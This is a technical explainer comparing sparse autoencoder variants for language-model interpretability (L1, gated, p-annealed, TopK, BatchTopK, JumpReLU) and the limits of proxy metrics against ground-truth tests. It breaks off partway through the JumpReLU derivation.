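# Comparing sparse autoencoder variants: proxy metrics and ground-truth tests

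## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its quality is hard to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, in the hope of breaking that activity into parts a person can understand. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants since 2023, mostly with evidence that the new variant reproduces the larger network's activity more accurately than earlier ones at the same level of simplicity. It is much harder to check whether the new variant also finds better parts.

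### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in early SAE work, this vector has 512 entries. Interpreting the vector one entry at a time mostly fails because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity.

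Directions look like a better unit than single entries. In models that turn words into vectors, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as though gender were a direction in the space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalised this to say that each feature, meaning a concept or variable that the model itself represents, has its own direction. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

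They had trouble defining a feature, though. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since a blend of cat and car would count. Limiting features to things humans understand would exclude chemistry that a protein-folding model may rely on but nobody has worked out yet. They used a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but said they were not much attached to it.

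A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more than n features has to let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. Interference can be low in a large space, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and because features that are rarely present rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

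*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, illustrates the mechanism with an even smaller case. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and independently present with probability p, are stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The estimate of the first feature is h when h is positive and 0 otherwise, and the estimate of the second applies the same rule to −h. This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and h is 0, just as when neither is present. This readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 95% when p is 0.05. A linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. The packing therefore depends on sparsity and a nonlinear readout, and the SAE uses both.

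How much of this carries over to real language models is uncertain, as Elhage and colleagues stressed. The SAE approach assumes that much of it does.

### The basic design

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, then finding those directions is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) supposed that a fixed set of ground-truth vectors generates the activations, and aimed to learn a dictionary that contains a near copy of each one.

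The usual baseline, in the form that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write it down, takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which compares x with many learned patterns, adds an offset to each result, and applies the ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries of z are the activations of the SAE's units, called latents, and a latent fires when its activation is above 0. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one column of W_dec, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant vector plus the decoder directions of the firing latents, each scaled by its latent's activation. The decoder directions form the dictionary, and their number is the dictionary's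 width.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty that adds up the latents' activations, with λ setting its weight relative to reconstruction accuracy. Researchers would prefer to penalise the *number* of firing latents, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they use the sum (the L1 norm) instead. Penalising the sum causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of how strongly latents should fire.

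Training could also halve every entry of z and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Without this constraint, training can lower the loss in a way that has nothing to do with finding features.

The researcher chooses the width, so it is not an estimate of how many features the model has. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Many papers also call the latents "features", which is unfortunate because whether the latents match the model's features still needs to be established. The loss does not refer to the model's features.

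### The standard scores

L0 measures sparsity. It is the average number of latents that fire on one input:

L0 = E[number of latents with zᵢ > 0]

Here E is an average over many inputs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs on language models, gives 20 to 200 as the range researchers usually examine.

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction reproduces:

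explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

where Var(x) is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one 1. The score treats all variation alike, though some of it may matter little to what the model goes on to predict.

For that reason researchers also measure loss recovered. They run the language model, replace its activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. The yardstick is cross-entropy (CE), the standard prediction loss, for which lower is better:

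loss recovered = 1 − (CE with reconstruction − CE intact) / (CE with deletion − CE intact)

Suppose the intact model has a cross-entropy of 3.0. Setting the activations to zero raises it to 10.0, while replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions raises it only to 3.2. Zeroing adds 7.0 to the loss, and the reconstructions avoid 6.8 of that increase, so loss recovered is 6.8/7, or about 0.97.

This near-perfect score depends heavily on the baseline. Zeroing a layer damages a language model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. If a gentler form of deletion raised the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE would score 1.8/2, or 0.90. Some researchers use a gentler baseline that replaces activations with their average, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores on the two baselines need separate interpretation. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent SAE recovers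 98.2% of the loss by the zeroing measure, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The remaining scores treat a latent as a yes-or-no detector for some property, such as "this token belongs to a French text". They need the right answer for every input. Let TP be the inputs where the latent fires and the property holds, FP those where it fires wrongly, and FN those where it stays silent although the property holds. Then

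precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent that fires on 50 tokens, 45 of them French, in a sample with 90 French tokens has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of about 0.64. Recall alone can be very misleading. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers every case in which the unit fires, so it scores highly on an automated rating that depends mostly on recall, even though it is far too broad.

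### Nobody has the list

People who use SAEs want latents that match the model's features. Scoring that directly would require a list of those features, and no such list exists for a language model. Researchers haven't even settled what form the features take. Shi and colleagues discuss a finding that some models represent days, months and years in circles, each within a two-dimensional plane that no single direction captures. The circles might instead come from several one-dimensional features squeezed together, and researchers still disagree about which explanation is right.

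Researchers train and compare SAEs on proxy metrics, which stand in for a quantity they cannot measure. The main ones are L0, explained variance and loss recovered. Another is the automated interpretability score, in which a language model describes what a latent responds to and then tries to predict its activations from that description. For years the default comparison has been the sparsity-fidelity frontier, the curve of the best reconstruction a variant reaches at each L0.

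An SAE can score perfectly on the proxy metrics and still explain nothing. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) gives the limiting case of an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1. If its dictionary contains every direction in the space, any activation lies exactly along one of them, and a single latent, firing with a strength equal to the activation's length, reconstructs it without error. Explained variance and loss recovered are both 1, at the lowest L0 that allows meaningful reconstruction. No real SAE could beat it on the frontier between sparsity and reconstruction, but its dictionary would only be a catalogue of activations. A French sentence about dogs and a French sentence about taxes would each get their own latent, with no sign that both are in French.

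A weaker form of the same incentive exists in real SAEs, whose dictionaries are finite. One latent for "French and about dogs" adds one to L0, where two separate latents would add two, and a wider dictionary has more room for such combinations. Gao and colleagues, who made the point about infinite width a year before SAEBench, therefore call it unfair to compare reconstruction error between SAEs of different widths. The incentive toward sparsity also produces feature absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on inputs that a more specific latent covers.

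Reconstruction is still worth measuring, because an SAE that loses most of the activation has plainly missed something. But a good reconstruction shows only that the dictionary can substitute for the activation. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from two further claims, that the SAE has found the model's own directions and that the model uses them.

### Four substitutes for the truth

A better test needs a reference that does not come from the SAE. Papers use four kinds of reference and tend to call all of them ground truth, although only one is ground truth in the strict sense.

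With synthetic data, researchers can check an SAE's dictionary against a complete list of the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, it chooses which features fire and how strongly, then adds up the results, so every direction and every firing is known. The test relies on the assumption that a language model's activations resemble these artificial ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose to make the features linear, and they also chose the frequencies, correlations and hierarchy. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test, which seems right because an SAE that fails under conditions made for it will probably fail on a language model too, while one that passes may still fail there.

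Board games make it possible to test SAEs from a trained network against known facts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on models that had learned to continue written records of chess and Othello games. The models receive only the moves, but the rules determine the board after each move. A program can therefore compute 768 facts about which piece is on which square in a chess position, such as whether a white knight is on f3. An SAE scores well if each fact has a latent that detects it accurately, as measured by F1.

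The rules of the game establish what is true of the board, but not how the model represents it or whether the model divides it into pieces and squares as a person would. There is decent evidence that the chess model tracks the position somehow, since it proposes a legal move 99.8% of the time and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on its activations) can recover the board state. But Karvonen and colleagues concede that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. A latent for a pattern that the model relies on but chess players have no word for would earn no credit.

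For ordinary language, researchers can't compute the ground truth from rules, so they use human labels instead. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification datasets, covering topics such as sentiment and the language of a text, and measured how well the best single latent predicts each label. This assumes that the model uses roughly the same concepts as the annotators, which Gao and colleagues list as a major limitation. A low score could mean that the SAE missed the concept or that the model hardly represents it. SAEBench's concept-based scores showed quite different patterns on the small model Pythia-160M than on the larger Gemma-2-2B, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this is because the smaller model represents the concepts more weakly. Some label-based tests also rely on an estimate of the model's features. To measure absorption, for example, SAEBench trains a probe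 to recognise a token's first letter, then treats the probe's direction as the model's true feature.

The last substitute is success at a task. One SAEBench test picks out latents that fire on texts about dangerous biology, forces them to negative values, and checks whether the model gets worse at questions on that subject while keeping its other knowledge. Task success comes closest to what a practical user cares about, and measuring it requires no list of features. But success may not mean that the autoencoder has isolated the right features. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few key latents may be enough to alter a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. Failure can also mislead, because the model has to be good at the task before a loss of skill can be measured. Gemma-2-2B was good enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets.

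## Gated and annealed sparsity penalties

The L1 penalty gives training a usable gradient towards sparsity, but it penalizes an activation's size as well as its presence. Two designs from 2024 try to remove the penalty on size. Gated SAEs change the encoder, and p-annealing changes the penalty during training.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

Suppose an SAE has one latent, and its decoder direction already matches a feature exactly. On some input the feature's true activation is a, and the latent's activation is f. The loss on that input is

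(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this loss with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, and setting the slope to 0 gives

f = a − λ/2

With a true activation of 5 and λ = 1, training therefore settles on f = 4.5, where the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, for a total loss of 4.75. At the correct value, f = 5, the error is 0 but the penalty is 5, so the total loss is higher.

The latent loses 0.5 whatever its true activation. An activation of 5 shrinks by a tenth, an activation of 1 shrinks by half, and an activation of 0.5 or less becomes zero. The feature's frequency doesn't affect the loss, because the calculation is the same on every input that contains the feature.

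Statisticians have long known this effect from the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a form of regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. SAE researchers use the L1 penalty for selection, but it also causes shrinkage. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the problem in SAEs to Tibshirani's 1996 account of L1 penalties.

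Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same effect and then looked for it in Pythia-70M. Their loss divides the squared error by the dimension of the activations, so the predicted shortfall is the penalty coefficient times the dimension, divided by 2. With a coefficient of 0.002 and 512 dimensions, every firing latent should be about 0.51 too low. On average, the SAEs' reconstructions were 84% to 89% as long as the original activations in the first five layers and 99.5% as long in the last layer.

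Length is a crude measure, though, because an SAE can produce short reconstructions without any shrinkage. If it leaves 20% of the squared length of the activations unexplained, and its errors are otherwise unbiased, its reconstructions have 80% of the squared length and so about 89% of the length. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of the gated SAE paper, use a measure that allows for this. They ask what single number γ the reconstructions should be divided by to make the squared error as small as possible. The answer is

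γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

γ is 1 for an unbiased SAE and below 1 for one that shrinks its activations. For ordinary L1 SAEs on the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ was 0.90 at an L0 of about 330 and fell to 0.72 at an L0 of about 11. A stronger penalty causes more shrinkage, as the formula for one latent predicts.

### Correcting the sizes after training

The simplest repair is to train an SAE as usual and then correct its activations. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent a scaling factor between encoder and decoder, froze the rest of the SAE, and trained the factors with no sparsity penalty. This cut squared error by 6%. It also closed 16% of the gap in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) between the intact language model and the same model running on reconstructions. When they also trained the decoder, the figures rose to 9% and 24%, and the reconstructions in the first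 five layers reached 92% to 98% of the original length, so shrinkage had caused some of the missing length. Training any part of the encoder without the penalty, even only its bias, made far more latents fire.

The learned corrections only partly match the one-latent formula. The formula implies that weak latents need the largest multipliers, and the correlation between a latent's multiplier and the logarithm of its average activation was indeed −0.71. But frequent latents also needed larger multipliers, with a correlation of 0.79, and the formula does not include frequency. Latents in a real SAE interfere with each other, which a one-latent model leaves out.

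Multiplying a latent's activation by a positive number doesn't change which tokens it fires on, and freezing the decoder keeps the dictionary the same. Yet the scaling raises explained variance and loss recovered. A variant that fixes shrinkage can therefore beat an L1 baseline on these standard scores without detecting any feature better.

The evidence is split on how much of the gain comes from correcting activation sizes alone. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that stores features in eight dimensions. Refitting the activation sizes while keeping the same latents active raised the L1 SAE's activations by 22.5% and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. The same refitting changed activations by only 0.05% in an SAE trained without an L1 penalty. This suggests that shrinkage accounts for nearly all of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap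 in the toy model.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a very different result on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. They froze a baseline SAE and learned one scale and one shift for the size of each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap between the baseline and their gated SAE remained. The result suggests that training under an L1 penalty also leaves the SAE with worse encoder or decoder directions, which correcting the activation sizes afterwards can't repair. Bal calls the toy setting the easy case for recovery, and the language model result is the better guide to practice, although it comes from one site in one small model.

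### The gated encoder

In a baseline SAE, each latent has one number whose sign determines whether it fires and whose size determines how strongly. Only the decision to fire needs a sparsity penalty, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the encoder into two paths.

The gate path computes

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

and latent i may fire only if πᵢ is above 0. The magnitude path computes

m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

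The latent's activation is mᵢ when its gate is open and 0 when its gate is closed. The decoder works as before.

Two separate encoders would give the SAE 50% more parameters. To avoid this, the design makes each row of W_mag a multiple of the matching row of W_gate:

row i of W_mag = exp(rᵢ) × row i of W_gate

The exponential keeps the multiple positive, so both paths compare x with the same pattern and can differ only in scale and offset. With this sharing, each latent needs only two extra parameters, rᵢ and a second bias. Sharing doesn't seem to reduce quality. On GELU-1L, SAEs with two fully separate encoders reconstructed slightly worse, and so did SAEs without rᵢ.

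With the split, the L1 penalty still selects which latents fire, but it no longer shrinks the activations of those that do. In the running example, let s be the match between x and the latent's pattern, and suppose s equals the true activation. The gate has a bias of −0.5, the magnitude path has a bias of 0, and rᵢ is 0. When s is 5, the gate value is 4.5, the same shrunken figure as before, but the latent's activation is 5. When s is 1, the gate value is 0.5 and the activation is 1. When s is 0.4, the gate value is −0.1, so the activation is 0.

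In this example, the activation is 0 up to s = 0.5 and equals s above that. A function with this jump is called a JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that every gated encoder with shared weights is equivalent to a single encoder followed by a JumpReLU. The threshold for latent i is b_mag − exp(rᵢ) × b_gate, where b_mag and b_gate are the biases for that latent.

### Three loss terms and a frozen decoder

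A step from closed to open has no useful gradient. Nudging πᵢ from 2.0 to 2.1 changes nothing in the output, so reconstruction error alone can't teach the gate when to open. The gated loss deals with this by adding two terms that act on π directly:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², trains the decoder and the magnitude path. No penalty applies to the magnitudes, so they aren't pushed below the values that best reconstruct x.

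The sparsity term adds up the positive gate values and pushes them down. By itself it would close every gate.

The auxiliary term counteracts the sparsity term by pushing gate values to be positive wherever their latents help with reconstruction. It treats the positive gate values as the latents' activations, sends them through the decoder, and measures how well the result matches x. Together, the sparsity and auxiliary terms are the ordinary L1 loss applied to the gate path. The gate values therefore shrink as in a baseline SAE, but this is harmless because the finished SAE uses only their signs.

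The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder. The copy has the same weights as the real decoder at every step of training, but the auxiliary term can't change them. Without the freeze, the decoder would learn partly from shrunken activations, which would let the L1 penalty bias the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the freeze on GELU-1L, reconstruction got worse at a given L0.

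The gated design reduces shrinkage, as intended. At the Gemma-7B site where the baseline's γ ranged from 0.72 to 0.90, the gated SAEs' γ ranged from 0.99 to 1.04. But elsewhere in the same model, one baseline run had a γ of 2.18 and one gated run a γ of 2.56, which means their reconstructions were more than twice as long as they should be. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also report that gated SAEs reconstruct better at a given L0 on nearly every site, and that human raters found their latents about as interpretable as the baseline's.

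It is less clear how much the gated dictionary itself improves. One test replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with a slower search algorithm that chose the latents for each input using only the decoder directions. The gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels, but the best baseline dictionary came close to the best gated one. Much of the gated SAE's lead therefore seems to come from an encoder that makes better use of its dictionary. The directions themselves, which one hopes stand for concepts, seem to improve less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

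The auxiliary term needs another pass through the decoder, which raises the compute for a training step by 50%. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, total training time usually rises by much less, because most of it is spent running the language model or reading stored activations from disk. They still compared their SAEs with baselines whose dictionaries were 50% wider, to equalize the compute.

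Karvonen and colleagues, in their board-game paper, say that gated SAEs need 50% more compute per forward pass during both training and inference. The inference figure seems inconsistent with the design, because a trained SAE no longer needs the auxiliary term and weight sharing lets it compare x with each pattern only once. A 50% increase at inference fits the version with two separate encoders, which the gated SAE paper tested and rejected.

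### Lowering p during training

Karvonen and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed the penalty to

λ Σ fᵢ^p

At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, fᵢ^p approaches 1 for every latent that fires and stays at 0 for every latent that doesn't, so the sum approaches the number of firing latents, which is what researchers originally wanted to penalise. At p = 0.2 the penalty is already much closer to a count. An activation of 5 adds 1.38 to the sum and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.63, whereas under L1 the larger activation adds 50 times as much as the smaller one.

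Training at p = 0.2 from the start would be simpler, but the optimisation problem is harder. With a fixed dictionary, choosing the activations that minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global and gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor one. Training a whole SAE isn't convex even at p = 1, because the dictionary is changing too. Below p = 1, the problem is no longer convex even with a fixed dictionary. The slope of the penalty, λp·f^(p−1), grows without limit as the activation f approaches 0, so a weakly active latent is pushed hard towards zero even if a larger activation would lower the total loss. Early in training, when the directions are still poor, many useful latents could be lost this way. Karvonen and colleagues saw runs get stuck in their first experiments with a low p.

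They therefore hold p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lower it linearly to 0.2 by the end of training. Training on 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192 takes about 36,600 steps, so the L1 phase is a little over a quarter of training. The method follows the strategy of using an easy problem to find the right region and then changing the problem gradually.

Changing p also changes the scale of the penalty. Activations above 1 cost less as p falls, and activations below 1 cost more. With a constant λ, Karvonen and colleagues found that the penalty was far too weak at the start, and the result was worse than training with a constant p. So each time p changes, they rescale λ:

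new λ = old λ × (Σ f^(old p) / Σ f^(new p))

Both sums run over all latents in the most recent batches, which the training program keeps in a queue. The two penalties are therefore equal on recent data, and the pressure towards sparsity doesn't jump when p changes. This method is called coefficient annealing.

For the single latent with an activation of 5, the L1 penalty at λ = 1 is 5. At p = 0.2 the sum is only 1.38, so λ has to rise to 5/1.38, or about 3.62, to keep the total at 5. The slope of the penalty at f = 5 is then

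3.62 × 0.2 × 5^(−0.8) ≈ 0.2

compared with a slope of 1 under L1. Shrinkage is half the slope, so it falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and the latent reports 4.9. As long as the total penalty stays equal, lowering p multiplies the shrinkage of this latent by p.

The effect on weak activations differs. The table shows each method applied to one latent, with λ = 1 for the L1 penalty and the gate, and λ = 3.62 for p = 0.2.

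| True activation | L1 penalty | Gated | p-annealed, at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L1 halves a true activation of 1, but at p = 0.2 the loss is lowest when the activation is zero. Lowering p shifts the penalty from strong activations to weak ones. This helps if the weak activations are interference from other features but hurts if they are real, and the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the two cases. The exact numbers depend on the loss. This example squares the distance between x and x̂, while Karvonen and colleagues use the distance itself.

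### Earlier non-convex penalties

Penalties of this kind are older than SAEs. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) lists log(1 + h²), which Olshausen and Field proposed for sparse coding in 1996. Like f^p with a low p, this penalty rises more and more slowly once an activation is large.

Karvonen and colleagues took their method from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Chartrand used a non-convex penalty for this purpose in 2007, and a later technique called p-continuation lowers p in stages. Compressed sensing is easier in one respect because the measurement matrix, which plays the role of the dictionary, is known. It also has a true sparsity level to aim for, whereas in interpretability the researcher usually chooses the level, as Chaudhry, Yano and Monod point out in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability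 in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The success of low-p penalties at recovering a signal from a known matrix is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence that an SAE will learn the right directions.

Others had already tried replacing the L1 penalty in SAEs. In early 2024, Jermyn and colleagues tested a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations, and Riggs and Brinkmann tested one based on square roots. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that these attempts had mixed success at reducing shrinkage. Unlike them, p-annealing changes p gradually.

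### Combining the two

Because p-annealing affects only the sparsity term, it can be added to a gated SAE. In the Gated-Annealed SAE, λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ becomes

λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ)^p

with the same schedule for p and the same rescaling of λ. The reconstruction and auxiliary terms stay as they were. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best starting value of λ was different from that of a plain gated SAE.

A gated SAE leaves its magnitudes unpenalised, but the L1 penalty still distorts the gate values, which determine which latents fire. Annealing brings that penalty closer to a count of open gates. Since gating leaves little shrinkage to remove, any benefit from adding annealing should appear in the selection of latents.

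Used separately, the two methods produce different encoders. Software written for an encoder with one matrix, one bias and a ReLU needs changes to run a gated SAE, whereas a p-annealed SAE is an ordinary ReLU SAE trained with a different loss. P-annealing also needs no auxiliary reconstruction, so it avoids the gated SAE's extra decoder pass during training. However, the researcher has to choose when annealing starts, the final value of p and how many batches the queue holds. The gated loss adds no such settings because its auxiliary term has a fixed weight of 1.

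Karvonen and colleagues found that, on the chess and Othello models, p-annealing reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did and scored comparably to gated SAEs at detecting facts about the board. Some of the gated SAEs had higher loss recovered.

### Dead latents and newer repairs

Fixing shrinkage does not ensure that an SAE uses its whole dictionary. Many SAEs contain dead latents, which never fire. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained p-annealed SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and found that only about 73% were alive. The L1 penalty is one cause of dead latents, since switching a latent off is an easy way to lower the penalty. A ReLU then makes recovery difficult, because a latent receives no gradient if its input to the ReLU is negative on every example.

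Their remedy is to constrain the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder weights to equal 1. A latent's response before biases is then exactly 1 when the encoder's input is just that latent's decoder direction. Adding this constraint to p-annealing left almost no dead latents and improved explained variance at most sparsity levels, though p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the loss at the sparsest settings. A method that reduces shrinkage can thus still leave about a quarter of its latents dead, and neither γ nor L0 would show this.

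Chaudhry and colleagues keep the L1 penalty but give each latent its own weight. Latents with a high average activation get a small weight, which limits their shrinkage, while latents with a low average get a large one. Training begins with equal weights and introduces the differences gradually, because a latent that has low activations early on would otherwise get a heavy penalty before it had learned anything. P-annealing begins at p = 1 for much the same reason, but it penalizes each activation according to its own size rather than the latent's average over many inputs.

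They also add a penalty on squared activations, which makes the solution more stable when decoder directions overlap but brings back some shrinkage of a different kind. In the one-latent example, a squared penalty with coefficient λ₂ divides the activation by 1 + λ₂, so strong activations shrink the most in absolute terms. On synthetic data with independent directions, their SAEs had no dead latents and slightly lower explained variance. With strongly overlapping directions, about 41% of the latents still died.

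All of these methods control sparsity through λ, and the researcher learns the resulting L0 only by training. The Google DeepMind team soon simplified the design in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). The new design keeps the JumpReLU implicit in the gated encoder, penalises L0 directly, and drops the L1 penalty and the auxiliary term.

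## Fixed activation counts, learned thresholds and nested dictionaries

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs let the researcher set L0 directly instead of tuning λ, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs use one of these activation rules but change the reconstruction objective. Matching Pursuit SAEs replace the encoder with a search that picks one latent at a time.

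### TopK

A TopK SAE computes a pre-activation for every latent, meaning the encoder's output before any sparsity rule. It keeps the k largest and sets the rest to 0:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

The decoder stays the same, and the loss is just the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Gao and colleagues took the TopK idea from the k-sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. L0 equals k by construction, so two TopK SAEs with the same k have the same sparsity.

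Without an L1 penalty, nothing shrinks the activations. Gao and colleagues tested this on trained SAEs by keeping the same latents active and refitting their activation values. This raised activations on average in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs.

TopK SAEs can still have dead latents, because a latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and they add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. During training, they flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for some number of tokens, typically 10 million. On each input, the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations then try to reconstruct the error that the live latents left behind:

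L_aux = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

Here ê is the dead latents' reconstruction. The term has a weight of about 1/32 in the total loss and increases training compute by about 10%. In their SAE with 16 million latents, 7% were dead at the end of training.

The rule also needs a partial sort of all the pre-activations, which is slow for a wide dictionary. *Jumping Ahead* reports that an approximate sort gives similar results much faster.

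A TopK SAE also adapts to the value of k it was trained with. Gao and colleagues changed k after training and found that reconstruction improved slightly when k was just above its original value, but got much worse as k increased further. They fixed this by adding a second loss term with four times as many active latents and one eighth of the weight, which made reconstruction at the original k slightly worse.

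The more basic objection is that every token must use exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the constraint should ideally apply to the average number of latents per token.

### BatchTopK

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) fixed the average number of active latents per input rather than the number for each input. For a batch of n inputs, their SAE keeps the n × k largest activations in the whole batch, regardless of which inputs they belong to.

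Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two inputs, A and B. The pre-activations are 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 on A, and 2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on B. TopK keeps the two largest on each input, so it discards A's 3 but keeps B's 0.3. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so A uses three latents and B uses one, still averaging two per input.

*Priors in Time* (2025) explains the difference between TopK and BatchTopK by comparing a limit on the number of latents to a penalty on each one. TopK sets a separate penalty for every input, whereas BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. Under BatchTopK, an input therefore gets another latent if that latent's activation is large enough compared with those on the other inputs.

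In one trained SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. The low counts came mostly from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. The design is meant to vary the count in this way, but it selects latents only by the size of their pre-activations. An input with large pre-activations therefore gets more active latents than one with small pre-activations, even if it doesn't contain more features.

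The batch causes a problem after training, because an interpretability tool's description of a text shouldn't depend on which other texts the researcher processed with it. In the example, B's activation of 2 is kept because A has only three larger ones. If A had a fourth activation larger than 2, B's latent would be switched off, even though B hadn't changed.

At inference, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a fixed threshold. They record the smallest activation that survives in each of many batches and take the average:

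θ = E[smallest positive activation in a batch]

If the smallest activation kept is 2 in one batch and 1.6 in another, θ is their average, 1.8. The SAE then keeps every activation above 1.8 on any input, which makes it a JumpReLU encoder with the same threshold for all latents. This thresholded form only approximates the training rule, though *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the two equivalent. The cut-off varies between batches during training while θ is constant, so L0 at inference can differ somewhat from k, especially on text unlike the training data.

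### JumpReLU

*Jumping Ahead* came out a few months before BatchTopK and gives every latent its own threshold. If πᵢ is the pre-activation of latent i and θᵢ its threshold, then

zᵢ = πᵢ if πᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

This addresses a weakness of the plain ReLU. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, because other features interfere. A ReLU SAE can silence these false alarms by lowering the latent's bias, but this also lowers every genuine activation, whereas a threshold leaves the large values alone. Gated SAEs have the same kind of threshold, but the JumpReLU loss penalises the number of firing latents directly:

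loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of i with πᵢ > θᵢ)

The threshold θᵢ is hard to learn because, like the step in the gated encoder, it receives no gradient. Moving it from 0.800 to 0.801 changes the loss only for the rare input whose pre-activation lies between those values.

The *average* loss over all inputs is smooth, however, because a small share of inputs lies just above any given threshold. Its slope is

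slope = p(θᵢ) × (E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] − λ), with Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)

p(θᵢ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many inputs a small change in the threshold would affect. Switching the latent off on such an input adds a squared error of Iᵢ and removes a penalty of λ. The latent's decoder direction is dᵢ.

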